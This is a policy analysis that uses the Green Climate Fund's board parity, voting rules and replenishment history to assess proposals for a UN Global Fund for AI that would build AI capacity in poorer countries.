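# The Green Climate Fund as a Model for an International AI Benefit-Sharing Fund

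## The Green Climate Fund and the proposals for an AI fund

The Green Climate Fund (GCF) is an international fund that pays for projects in developing countries that cut greenhouse gas emissions or help people cope with a changing climate. Governments agreed to create it in 2010 under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty behind the annual UN climate conferences. It is the world's largest multilateral climate fund. Since 2024, UN bodies and academic researchers have proposed an international fund for artificial intelligence (AI) to help poorer countries obtain the computing power, data and skills that AI requires. The designers of an AI fund must decide what it is for, who governs it, who pays, and how the money reaches recipients. The GCF's founders faced the same decisions, and there is now a decade of operations by which to judge their choices.

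### How the Green Climate Fund works

The GCF's founding charter commits it to promoting a "paradigm shift towards low-emission and climate-resilient development pathways". *Green Climate Fund*, a profile on the climate finance tracking website Climate Funds Update, lists power generation, transport, buildings, forests, health, water and infrastructure among the areas it funds. Over time, the GCF aims to divide its money evenly between mitigation (cutting emissions) and adaptation (coping with the effects of climate change). It reserves at least half of the adaptation share for the least developed countries, small island states and African countries. It provides grants, cheap loans, equity and guarantees, as well as "readiness" support to help governments and national institutions prepare to use the fund. All developing countries that are party to the convention are eligible.

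The fund is legally independent but accountable to the convention. The convention's member countries meet every year as the Conference of the Parties. They give the GCF's board guidance on policies and priorities, and the board reports to them annually. The board has 24 seats, split equally between developed and developing countries. It sets the fund's policies and decides whether to fund each project. A secretariat in Songdo, South Korea, does the daily work. The World Bank, as trustee, manages the trust fund that contributors pay into.

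The GCF works through accredited entities rather than running projects itself. These are organisations, such as development banks, UN agencies and national ministries, that it has vetted to submit proposals and handle its money. Each recipient government appoints a national designated authority, an office that deals with the GCF on its behalf. If a development bank wants to finance flood defences, for example, it writes a proposal in consultation with the national authority, which must issue a letter stating that it has no objection. The secretariat then assesses the proposal, and an independent panel of technical experts judges it against the fund's six investment criteria. The board rejects the proposal or approves it, sometimes with conditions. If the board approves it, the secretariat and the bank must still negotiate a legal agreement before the fund can release any money.

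Almost five years passed between the decision to create the GCF and the approval of its first projects. Governments proposed the fund in December 2009 and decided to create it in December 2010. The board first met in August 2012, the secretariat began work in December 2013, and contributors made their first pledges in 2014. In May 2015 the fund could start committing money because contributors had signed agreements for more than half of their pledges. The board approved the first projects that November.

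By October 2025, the GCF's board had approved $19.3 billion for 336 active projects and programmes in 134 countries, and the fund had accredited 158 entities, according to Liane Schalatek's March 2026 briefing for Climate Funds Update. Including money from other financiers, these projects and programmes are worth $78.7 billion. The $19.3 billion is approved funding, which is transferred later.

### What sharing the benefits of AI means

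*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, defines AI benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. It distinguishes three forms. Countries and companies can share the resources used to build AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. They can share access to finished systems through apps, through paid interfaces that let other software call on a model, or by releasing models for anyone to download. Or they can share the financial proceeds, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on them.

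Money is the most flexible of the three because a recipient can spend it on computing power, access, or anything else. Dennis and colleagues discuss a multilateral fund mainly under this heading. AI companies and the states that host them would pay into the fund, which would make grants for development goals or for the infrastructure on which AI depends. The narrower UN proposals would collect money and donated goods but use them only for AI capacity, so they are effectively a form of resource sharing. The GCF similarly takes in general public money but funds only climate projects.

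Dennis and colleagues themselves raise the objection that such a fund may be redundant. Software spreads more easily than physical technology, and users in more than 150 countries had downloaded Llama 2, an openly released model from Meta, hundreds of millions of times. The price of using leading models has fallen steeply, and most people will never need to train a model to benefit from one. If markets spread AI everywhere within a few years, a fund would be paying for access that people would have gained anyway.

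Part of the reply concerns cost. Dennis and colleagues calculate that, at prices from about 2024, a month of moderate use of a leading model through a paid interface cost about $18, or roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. This is the weaker part of the reply, because the figures are two years old and prices in this market drop quickly. The lack of internet access is a more persistent problem, because cheaper models do not help people who cannot get online. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, cite an International Telecommunication Union estimate that two billion people, about a quarter of humanity, have no internet access.

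Neither point justifies every kind of fund. A fund that bought subscriptions for people already online would probably be wasting its money within a few years. People who are offline most obviously need cables and electricity, which development banks already finance. The case is stronger for funding things that companies have little commercial reason to provide, such as training data in minor languages or expertise inside a small country's ministries. The UN's proposals concentrate on these.

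### The UN advisory body's proposal

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, formed a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), recommended a global fund for AI to "put a floor under the AI divide". The members wrote that they did not intend to guarantee access to computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get, and that more computing power may not always be the answer.

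What they had in mind was a shared minimum. The fund would pay for:

- computing resources on which developers from countries without their own could train and adjust models;
- test environments and tools for checking models;
- governance and safety solutions that work across borders;
- data sets and research for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals;
- a library of models and curated data.

One example is a small or medium-sized model that trains farmers in their local language. Users would share the computing facilities by time slot and pay reasonable fees towards the running costs. The advisory body thought "a relatively modest fund" could create this minimum infrastructure, but it named no sum. It wanted the fund to finance its first projects within six months of being established. The GCF took more than three years from its first board meeting to reach the same point.

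The advisory body listed several models for the fund's operations: CERN, the European physics laboratory; Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries; the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria (hereafter "the disease fund"); the Complex Risk Analytics Fund, which pools data for crisis response; and commercial platforms that rent out computing time. The GCF was not among them, but the members did use climate change as an analogy. They wrote that the costs of dealing with it fall unevenly, so poorer countries need help to join the common effort, and that the same holds for AI. The Inquirer's *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* (2024) also made the comparison, presenting the fund as a way for the West to avoid repeating its mistakes on climate change with technology.

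The analogy is loose. When a project in Kenya avoids a tonne of carbon dioxide, Germany benefits as much as Kenya does, so a contributor to the GCF's mitigation work is partly helping itself. A Swahili data set does much less for Germany. The difference is one of degree, since the GCF aims to spend half its money on adaptation, which mostly benefits the recipient. The advisory body argued that contributors to AI capacity would benefit too, because working together would build habits of cooperation, soften geopolitical competition, and give countries with different rules a reason to adopt common templates for governing AI. Dennis and colleagues add that leading AI states might support benefit sharing to win partners and open markets for their own companies. These are real motives, but the benefits are harder to measure than tonnes of carbon, and the motives may lead a fund to favour the countries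 that matter most to its contributors.

Developed countries accepted duties to finance climate action when they joined the convention, but no treaty imposes a similar duty for AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh try to supply a moral basis for one. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, based on human rights, beneficence, the luck of birth, the collective history of knowledge and global economic justice. They leave open which institutions should deliver these benefits.

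### The Secretary-General's $1 billion to $3 billion fund

UN member states did not adopt the advisory body's fund outright. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, they asked Guterres to work out voluntary ways to finance AI capacity. He reported back to the General Assembly in July 2025. His report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025, A/79/966), contains the most concrete version of the Global Fund for AI so far.

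The report sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable connectivity, little computing power or expertise, and usually no national AI strategy. Tier 1 countries have begun pilot projects in areas such as health and farming. Tier 4 countries build the most advanced models. The Global Fund for AI would concentrate on tier 0, with some support for tier 1. It would aim to give each country a minimum capacity in skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy and a part in international cooperation. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

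This choice of recipients offers an answer to the redundancy objection. Guterres argued that in tiers 0 and 1 the expected risk-adjusted return on capital is often too low to attract enough private money. Markets may bring chatbots to these countries without bringing computing centres or trained regulators. The argument is plausible, but it shows only that private investors will not build this capacity. There is little evidence on whether the capacity is worth more to a poor country than a clinic or a road.

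Guterres proposed an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. This is far less than the GCF's $19.3 billion, but the gap is smaller when measured per country per year. The GCF approved about $14 million per country per year over its first decade. If the AI fund spread $3 billion evenly over the 92 states that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get about $33 million, or between $8 million and $16 million a year. With $1 billion, each would get a third as much. At the upper end of the range, the AI fund's annual support per country would therefore be similar to the GCF's, for a much narrower task.

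The two funds would differ more in lifespan. The GCF has no end date, and the Conference of the Parties would have to approve its closure. Guterres suggested that the Global Fund for AI could be time-limited, with benchmarks and an exit strategy. Alongside the fund, he also wanted a platform where funders coordinate their efforts and a mechanism to channel donated goods and expertise to countries at any tier.

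Guterres again drew his models mainly from global health, and none from the GCF. The report's case study of the disease fund describes how it ties payments to results, and suggests tying the AI fund's payments to milestones in AI capacity. Another case study covers the bonds that raise money early for Gavi's vaccine programmes. For the AI fund's basic form, Guterres looked to the UN's own multi-partner trust funds, which pool contributions from several donors.

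### The Oxford comparison of nine funds

*Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, February 2026), a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines the GCF more closely. It discusses how low- and lower-middle-income countries can pay for data, algorithms and computing power. It gives no total budget, and its framework could guide several funders as easily as one new fund.

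They expect the right kind of money to change as a country advances. Public loans and grants would fund the foundations, mixed public and private finance would fund improvements to them, and commercial capital would fund much of the later expansion. They suggest releasing the money in four steps. A country writes an investment case. A "parity board" and an independent scientific council review it. The country then receives enough money for 12 months and sets baselines for measuring progress. After a year, a review determines the next instalment.

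To arrive at this design, Velasco and colleagues first surveyed funding mechanisms in health, climate, infrastructure and technology for features that seemed to go with success or failure. They then applied those features to nine funds:

- Gavi
- the disease fund
- the Green Climate Fund
- the Global Environment Facility
- the UN Technology Bank
- the Global Infrastructure Facility
- the Global Financing Facility
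- the Adaptation Fund
- the Just Transition Transaction, which supports South Africa's move away from coal

They chose funds that differ as much as possible in sector and mandate. They reasoned that a feature common among successful funds in such different fields is less likely to be specific to one field, and so may carry over to AI.

The authors acknowledge that they drew on the nine cases selectively and that their method does not allow statistical generalisation, so they ask readers to treat the patterns as hypotheses. They know of no published research that systematically tests which ways of financing AI capacity work in low-income countries, since AI became a development priority only after about 2018. They also concede that spending on AI could take money from health and education, and that a country that waits may be able to adopt the technology more cheaply.

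The comparison also lacks a common measure of success. Velasco and colleagues credit Gavi's governance with the $23 billion Gavi has mobilised, the Adaptation Fund's with 183 local projects, and the Global Environment Facility's with protected land and avoided emissions. These results cannot be used to rank the funds, and each depended on much besides governance. The short verdicts in the paper's annexes list "donor dominance" at the disease fund and power imbalances at Gavi, yet the paper draws its four-step procedure from the lessons of those two funds.

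They criticise the GCF's governance for centralised decision-making, a rigid strategic framework, insufficient transparency and an asymmetry of power. They praise the rule that national authorities must approve projects, but note that international organisations dominate implementation. At least one of their facts about the fund looks wrong. They say its target is $100 billion by 2030, whereas Schalatek reports that its executive director's ambition is $50 billion by that year. They may have confused the fund's target with developed countries' separate promise of $100 billion a year in climate finance from all sources.

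The Oxford paper uses the GCF as one of nine pieces of evidence, citing it as an example of country ownership and a warning about governance. It engages with the fund more than the other two proposals do, but it does not propose a GCF for AI. Dennis and colleagues, who suggest a fund for AI applications in development, also take their precedents from health. They cite Gavi, the disease fund and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which finances vaccine research.

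This preference makes some sense if the aim is the one Guterres set. A minimum package for the least prepared countries, with milestones and a closing date, resembles a vaccination programme more than the transformation of an energy system. The Oxford paper describes a longer and more open-ended process, in which loans and private capital gradually replace grants. The GCF is a closer model for that purpose because it has a wide range of instruments and a broad mandate.

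### Where the Global Fund for AI stands

In February 2026 Guterres renewed his appeal, calling for a fund with a target of $3 billion, the top of his earlier range, according to the text published by the Daily Tribune (2026). He described this as less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue. He named no contributor in the appeal. He welcomed member states' response to another of his requests, a network for exchange and cooperation on AI capacity-building, but a network requires much less money from governments than a fund does.

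The Global Fund for AI was then still a proposal with a stated cost. It is unclear whether any government has pledged money since, at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 or elsewhere. Guterres was due to co-host his next large meeting on AI in Barbados on 23 November 2026, but its emphasis was on safety. The UN's preview, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026), described a special summit meant to close the gap between accelerating risks and many countries' ability to deal with them. There is certainly political interest in AI. At the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, compared with three in 2017.

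Regional efforts have gone further, at least in Africa. In October 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were beginning to implement their AI 10 Billion Initiative, first in five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). A month later the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed a separate $10 billion fund for the continent (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). Both follow the $60 billion Africa AI Fund that leaders proposed in Kigali in April 2025. Guterres had cautioned in his 2025 report that several such announcements lacked clear sources of money, and that multiple funds could compete and duplicate each other's work. He calculated that even a fund that reached all 54 African countries would leave 48 vulnerable states in other regions without assured support.

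## Choosing who governs the fund

An AI fund's board will decide which countries and projects receive its money. Developed countries hold 12 seats on the GCF's board and developing countries hold the other 12, regardless of how much they pay in.

### How the parity board works

Developing countries divide their 12 seats by region. According to the UNFCCC's *Launching the Green Climate Fund*, the Asia-Pacific, African, and Latin American and Caribbean groups have three seats each. Small island states have one, the least developed countries have one, and countries outside these groups have one. Each group nominates its own members.

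Developed countries divide their 12 seats among themselves. Every member has an alternate, often from another country. On the Green Climate Fund's June 2026 member list, Canada's alternate is Belgian and Saudi Arabia's is South Korean. Developed and developing countries each supply one of the two co-chairs, currently Leif Holmberg of Sweden and Seyni Nafo of Mali. Civil society and business each have two observers, who can speak but not vote.

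Developing countries wanted this arrangement because of their experience with older climate funds. *The Green Climate Fund*, by Basak and Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen, traces the GCF's creation to these countries' frustration with complicated procedures and with donors' control over decisions and allocations. Developed countries cared more about value for money. In 2014 their board members proposed tying votes to contributions, and developing-country members refused (Bose 2019, *Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting*).

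### How a decision passes

The board normally decides by consensus, meaning that no member blocks the decision. Members who dislike a proposal can record a reservation, dissociate themselves from it or leave the room. Until 2019 the board had no other way to decide when consensus failed, so a single member could stop a project. Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects* reports, for example, that the United Kingdom refused to back grants for rural development in Argentina and Paraguay in 2017, and that the US member blocked a Chinese project in 2018.

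In July 2019, after a negotiation that ended at three in the morning, the board adopted a voting procedure. It is for use only as a "last resort", according to the decision in the Green Climate Fund's *Report on the activities of the Co-Chairs* (2019). The full procedure appears in the same volume of board papers as the Green Climate Fund's *Audited Financial Statements*. It has three steps:

1. The co-chairs jointly determine that the board has exhausted all efforts to reach consensus. If a member objects, four-fifths of the members voting must confirm the determination.
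2. The co-chairs put forward the version of the decision that they think most members support. Each member has one vote.
3. The decision passes if at least four-fifths of the members present and voting support it, unless four or more members from the same side vote against it.

Suppose a solar project in Kenya comes to a vote, with all 24 members present and none abstaining. Four-fifths of 24 is 19.2, so the project needs 20 votes, and any five opponents can block it. Four opponents can block it only if they all represent developing countries or all represent developed countries. A vote of 20 to 4 therefore fails if all four opponents are from developing countries, but passes if two are from each group. To pass, a project needs the support of at least nine of the 12 members in each group.

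The rule that four members from one side can block a decision adds little to the four-fifths threshold. On a board of 24, it changes the result only when exactly four members vote against and all four are from the same side. The threshold alone would let developing countries block decisions with far fewer than 12 seats. Parity still matters because it gives them a co-chair with equal power over the agenda and lets a third of their members block a decision.

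The compromise was also stricter than the co-chairs' first draft, which required two-thirds of the whole board and two-thirds of each side, so 16 votes could have passed a project. The US member had asked for a threshold of 75%, while the Egyptian member wanted any three members of one side to be able to block a decision. Giving the two sides equal power did not give the countries within each side equal power. Jeremiah Sokan of Liberia objected that the least developed countries, with one seat, would need three allies to block anything.

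One member can still block decisions that the procedure doesn't cover, including amending the procedure, moving the headquarters, excluding a developing country from any type of finance, and letting contributors restrict their money to particular regions or sectors. For senior appointments, members hold secret ballots until one candidate has two-thirds of the votes, and the board then confirms the result by consensus.

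The first step caused trouble in 2021, when the two sides disagreed about a framework for measuring projects' results. Bose (2021) reports in *Green Fund Board wrangles over decision-making procedures* that the co-chairs determined that consensus was still possible, developed-country members objected, and the co-chairs put their determination to a vote. Twelve members supported it, eight opposed it and four abstained, well short of four-fifths. The African members argued that the procedure covered only a determination that consensus had failed, not one that talks should continue. The talks continued anyway, and a small group settled the dispute before the meeting ended.

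### What parity has produced

The board's worst breakdown came at its four-day meeting in July 2018. The developing countries' co-chair was absent, and members could not agree on a replacement. Developing countries also complained that nobody had consulted them on the agenda. The dispute delayed the meeting by almost two days, according to Devex's *At the UN's Green Climate Fund, the honeymoon is over*. Members also failed to agree on how to begin the next fundraising round, because developed countries wanted a voting rule and other policies in place first.

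The two sides have also disagreed for years about strategy. The board approved its strategic plan for 2020–2023 only after that period had begun. Climate Funds Update lists the main disputes: how much outside money the GCF should aim to attract, how much of its own money should go through recipient countries' institutions, how far to increase adaptation funding, and how large a role to give private companies. These questions remain contentious, but the board approved the next plan on time, in July 2023, after contributors insisted on seeing it before they pledged.

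At a meeting in Dushanbe, Tajikistan, in the summer of 2026, developed-country members of the GCF board wanted the fund to seek money from a wider range of contributors, and developing-country members accused them of trying to escape their obligations. Chatterjee (2026), in *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles*, reports that the board adopted a procedural decision and postponed the policy questions to no later than its first meeting of 2027. At the same meeting it approved ten projects worth $369 million, after approving a record $3.26 billion in 2025. The board's divisions seem to delay its policy decisions more than its project approvals.

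The parity board also survived the departure of a major member. On 8 January 2026 the United States, which had already cancelled its unpaid pledges, left the fund and gave up its seat. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2026) said in *Treasury Announces the United States’ Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund* that participation no longer fitted the Trump administration's priorities. The administration had also decided to leave the climate convention, and the Green Climate Fund (2026) noted in response that only the convention's members can have representatives on the board. Seven weeks later, Holmberg (2026) informed the secretariat in *Announcement of the formation a new board seat* that developed countries had given the seat to Austria, with Australia as alternate.

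This restored the balance of 12 to 12. If votes had depended on contributions, the American share would have passed to the remaining contributors. The departure did remove one persistent objector, the US member, who had insisted that the GCF open its planned regional offices in phases. Japan's representative took up the demand in spring 2026, but Third World Network, an advocacy group, reports that opposition from developing-country members forced the board to drop it.

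### Legitimacy or deadlock

*Design by Transitional Committee* (Treichel, *Climate Policy*, 2025) compares the GCF's outcomes with the aims of the 2010 decision that founded it. Treichel finds that governments achieved equal representation but had mixed results in widening the sources of finance and increasing funding for adaptation. The fund has generally met the aims that governments stated definitively and done less well on those they worded ambiguously.

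The World Bank's role was a major source of tension in the committee that designed the GCF, and the bank remains the trustee. Development banks and agencies lent the committee its technical staff, and Treichel concludes that these staff had an outsized influence. The same organisations now receive most of the GCF's money. That fits her conclusion, but large development banks and UN agencies would probably have won much of the money anyway, because they already had the staff and experience to run big projects. Her advice to seek technical help from a wider group would still apply to an AI fund, where technology companies could easily offer to lend the experts.

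The case for parity is that recipients are more likely to accept a board's refusals and conditions if they hold half its seats. Basak and Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen distinguish between the legitimacy an institution gains from inclusive procedures and the legitimacy it gains by solving problems. Parity helps with inclusion, but a board that cannot make decisions loses the legitimacy that comes from solving problems. In 2019, several developed-country members said a "governance crisis" made contributions hard to justify at home. Egypt's member replied that they had offered too little evidence for this claim.

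Consensus seems more to blame than parity for deadlock at the GCF. Britain and the United States could have used their vetoes however the board's seats were divided. But parity does encourage members to treat disputes as contests between two blocs, even when interests cut across the blocs. Some of the countries most exposed to climate change joined donors in calling for governance reform, while Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iran were the last to accept the voting rule.

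The GCF's charter left the board to write its own voting rule, and the board took seven years from its first meeting to do so. An AI fund that is supposed to finish its work in a few years could not wait that long, so its founders would need to put the rule in the charter.

### The boards proposed for AI

Velasco and colleagues propose a parity board but do not define its two sides in the main text of their paper. A scientific council would work alongside the board and could veto funding for algorithms. The GCF's expert panel already screens projects strictly. In mid-2021 it endorsed only four of the seven projects that the secretariat had put forward, and the GCF's board approved four.

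The Oxford paper also recommends that no contributor hold more than 20% of the votes. This cap would have no effect on a board like the GCF's, where each member has one vote, or about 4% of the total. It would matter only if votes depended at least partly on money, as developed countries wanted in 2014. The fund could combine equal and contribution-based voting by giving recipients half the votes in equal shares and contributors the other half in proportion to their payments. Under the cap, at least three contributors would then have to share the contributors' half. If the fund also used the GCF's four-fifths threshold, a contributor at the 20% limit could not block a decision alone.

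The 2025 United Nations report suggests a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other stakeholders, including representatives of beneficiaries. It does not specify how many seats each group would have. Independent panels would assess investments, and smaller donors and civil society would give their views through an advisory group. Such a committee could probably start work sooner than a parity board, because governments would not have to negotiate 24 seats. But without a guaranteed share of the votes, recipients would have less protection than they have at the GCF.

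The same report presents the disease fund as a model. Its board includes donor and recipient governments, charities, companies, foundations and communities affected by the diseases. These communities can tell the board whether a programme works for the people it is meant to help. It is less obvious who would take their place on an AI fund's board, since farmers, patients and speakers of minor languages have little in common as users of AI.

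Wider membership does not prevent donors or companies from steering a fund. Velasco and colleagues write that indicators chosen by the disease fund's donors displaced local health targets in Liberia. They also blame the drug industry's seats on Gavi's board for keeping pricing data opaque.

### Where to draw the line for AI

The GCF's division into developed and developing countries comes from the 1992 climate convention and already causes friction over money. At the Dushanbe meeting, France's member regretted that "wealthy Gulf countries" had not pledged, and Saudi Arabia's member defended their record as aid donors, according to GCF Watch's *Daily Updates*.

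The GCF board's division between developed and developing countries fits AI less well. Velasco and colleagues cite a count in which US institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese institutions 15 and European ones 3. China sits on the developing side of the board, while most countries on the developed side produce few such models or none. The count is two years old and leaves out countries whose strength lies in chips, but it shows extreme concentration.

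The table compares the GCF's current membership with a hypothetical board that separates AI producers from everyone else. The producers' 12 seats are allocated by each one's share of the 58 models counted, which gives the United States 8.3 seats, China 3.1 and Europe 0.6 before rounding.

| Basis of division | First side: 12 seats | Second side: 12 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Climate convention (GCF board, June 2026) | Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom | China, Costa Rica, Gambia, Georgia, Ghana, Kenya, Kiribati, Mali, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Uruguay |
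| AI production (hypothetical) | United States (8), China (3), Europe (1) | Costa Rica, Gambia, Georgia, Ghana, Japan, Kenya, Kiribati, Mali, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Uruguay |

On the Green Climate Fund's board, the countries expected to contribute hold 12 seats, ten of them filled by Europeans. This group has money but little AI technology. An AI fund could add the United States to it, but China, the second-largest producer of leading models, would still be among the recipients. That might be tolerable for a fund that collects only cash, since Germany and Norway can pay for computing power without producing leading models. It would work badly for a fund that relied on donated models or computing time.

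The production-based board has the opposite problem. The United States could block any decision with its own eight votes, while China, with three, would need one more vote to do so. The two rivals would have to agree on a co-chair. Japan, a likely contributor, would sit with Kiribati and Mali. Giving each producing country a single vote would reduce American dominance, but there would be too few major producers to fill 12 seats.

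Neither board includes the companies that own most of the technology. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models in 2024, and a government's vote on a fund's board would not oblige a company to share anything. Companies might give more if they had seats, but they would also vote on grants that recipients could spend on those companies' products. Velasco and colleagues would limit any one vendor to 25% in the computing part of the programme. Developing countries may resist giving companies any vote. In Dushanbe, Pakistan's representative insisted that contributors other than governments should have no governance rights at the GCF.

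An AI fund would do better to divide its seats between contributors and recipients. It could define recipients as countries in tiers 0 and 1 of the UN's five tiers of AI capacity. Those countries would hold 12 seats, and governments that gave money, computing time or models would hold the other 12. China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia could then join as contributors without first settling whether they are developed countries. The fund could update the list at each fundraising round.

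This division also has drawbacks. Countries in the middle tiers that neither gave nor received money would have no seat. A country that advanced to tier 2 would lose both its funding and its vote as a recipient, so governments near the boundary would have reason to dispute their ratings. The fund would therefore need an assessor that both contributors and recipients trusted.

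## Raising the money

Contributors to the GCF decide for themselves how much to give. An AI fund would probably start on the same terms, since UN member states asked Guterres only for options for voluntary funding.

### How the GCF collects its money

The GCF raises money in rounds called replenishments, each of which pays for a four-year period. Preparations for the 2024–2027 round began in July 2022. Potential contributors held three meetings on the fund's finances and rules, and in October 2023 Germany hosted a conference in Bonn where governments announced their pledges. A pledge becomes a confirmed contribution once the government signs a contribution agreement. The GCF aims to have all agreements signed within a year, but some take much longer. Italy pledged €300 million in Bonn and had still not signed at the end of 2025.

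Governments then have up to nine years to pay, according to Climate Funds Update, and earn credits for paying early. They can pay in cash or deposit promissory notes, which the trustee cashes later. Most contributions are grants. Loans and capital contributions may each make up no more than 20% of the total, and under the policy adopted in 2019, contributors could not earmark their money for particular uses.

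The table shows the status of each round as of 31 July 2026, according to the Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions (Initial Resource Mobilization)* (2026).

| Round | Pledged | Confirmed | Paid in cash or promissory notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, launched in 2014 | $9.32 billion | $9.31 billion | $9.31 billion |
| 2020–2023 | $9.87 billion | $9.87 billion | $9.85 billion |
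| 2024–2027 | $10.50 billion | $10.01 billion | $5.52 billion |

Governments pledged $10.3 billion in the first round, but the United States later cancelled $1 billion of its share. Credits for early payment raise the 2024–2027 pledges to $10.64 billion, the total the GCF usually publishes.

These totals use exchange rates fixed for each pledging conference, so they can overstate what the fund has to spend. Japan's first pledge, of 154 billion yen, counted as $1.5 billion in 2014. At July 2026 rates it would be worth $978 million. An AI fund that collected yen and euros but bought chips priced in dollars would run the same risk.

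### What it costs to depend on a few donors

Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and Sweden account for three-quarters of the 2024–2027 pledges. The United States would have been the largest contributor, with the $3 billion it pledged after the Bonn conference, but in early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled that pledge and the unpaid $1 billion of the 2014 pledge. The United States has paid $2 billion of the $6 billion it has promised the GCF since 2014.

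Some published totals for the round include the American pledge of $3 billion, and others don't. Reuters' *UN Green Climate Fund pledges reach $9.3 billion in second replenishment round* left it out, as does the $10.5 billion in the table. Climate Funds Update lists the pledge in its own table but excludes it from the total. Adding the pledge to the $10.5 billion gives $13.5 billion, of which the American share was 22%. An older total of $12.83 billion included the pledge and would make the share 23%. The lost $3 billion equals about one year of project approvals at the GCF's planned rate of $2.7 billion to $3 billion a year.

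After the first Trump administration left $2 billion of the 2014 American pledge unpaid, other donors made up for the shortfall. Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Norway and Sweden doubled their contributions in their own currencies, and contributors other than the United States together gave about a third more in 2020–2023 than in the first round. Other donors have not made up the difference this time, and one of the countries that doubled its contribution is now cutting it.

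*UK no longer top UN Green Climate Fund donor* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the United Kingdom told the GCF it would pay £815 million for 2024–2027 instead of £1.62 billion. British government sources support only parts of this account. A minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office* confirms the original pledge, stated as $2 billion. The UK Government's *International Climate Finance Strategy* (2026) confirms that aid will fall from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. It calls the country one of the GCF's largest donors but gives no figure for its contribution. At the end of July, the GCF still listed the full £1.62 billion as confirmed.

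The evidence that the United Kingdom is halving its contribution therefore comes from press reports. They are probably accurate, because one quotes an email in which the GCF's executive director warned the board of a "material impact" on projects. If so, the round will shrink by about $1 billion to $9.5 billion, less than the previous round raised. The United Kingdom had signed an agreement for the whole amount, so even a confirmed contribution may not arrive in full.

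Slow payment can also hold a fund back. In 2022 the GCF's board approved 19 projects worth $1.42 billion, about half of the $2.9 billion it had approved in 2021. Approvals fell because of the payment schedule, even though all 34 contributors had confirmed their pledges for that round in full by November 2022. The board can approve projects only up to its "commitment authority", which depends on the cash, promissory notes and confirmed contributions it can count on at the time. The secretariat had warned in 2021 that scheduled payments would not support the usual $2.5 billion or so of approvals in 2022, and by October 2022 the board had authority for only $579 million. The $2 billion that the United States still owed from its 2014 pledge would have more than covered the drop in approvals.

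The next round, for 2028–2031, has barely begun. In November 2026, at the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, Solomon Islands became the first country to pledge (Green Climate Fund, 2026). *Solomon Islands pledges USD$400k to GCF* (PINA, 2026) gives the sum as $400,000. The gesture is striking from a small island state, but the money will not pay for much. The main pledging conference will probably be in late 2027. The secretariat's earlier work programme set a goal of $17 billion for the round, but the current one omits it because funding conditions have changed so much.

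### Where an AI fund could find money

The simplest option is to ask governments and foundations for grants. This needs no new financial mechanisms, but the fund would compete for shrinking aid budgets. In the International Development Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), British MPs asked the development minister, Jenny Chapman, about a new fund for tropical forests that the United Kingdom had helped to design but had not invested in. Chapman replied that the government had no large sums available for new things, and that it had already made "big bets" on the disease fund, Gavi and the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. An AI fund would probably get the same answer. Foundations face fewer political constraints and could pay for a pilot, but few could supply $1 billion alone.

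Another proposal is a voluntary contribution of 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of technology transactions. Raising $1 billion would take $10 trillion of transactions at 0.01%, roughly a twelfth of the world's annual economic output, or $2 trillion at 0.05%. A company with annual sales of $500 billion, which only the largest technology companies approach or exceed, would contribute $50 million at the lower rate and $250 million at the higher one. Raising $1 billion would therefore take 20 such companies at the lower rate or four at the higher one.

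Each company would pay little, at most 50 cents on every $1,000 of sales, but it would have to volunteer while its competitors remained free to refuse. A government could solve that problem by making the charge compulsory for companies on its territory, though the government's own participation would still be voluntary. Many of the largest technology companies are American, and the administration that left the GCF seems very unlikely to impose a charge on them for a UN fund.

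Bonds would let the fund spend donors' money sooner. Donor governments sign binding commitments to pay over many years, a financing body sells bonds backed by those commitments, and the fund can spend the proceeds immediately. The donors' later payments go to the bondholders. For example, if governments committed $200 million a year for ten years and investors wanted 4% interest, the fund could raise about $1.6 billion at the start. The donors would still pay $2 billion in total, so bonds change when the money arrives but do not add to it. They would suit a fund that plans to do its work in two to four years. They would also require firmer promises than the GCF has received, because investors would charge more, or not invest, if a donor could halve its contribution midway.

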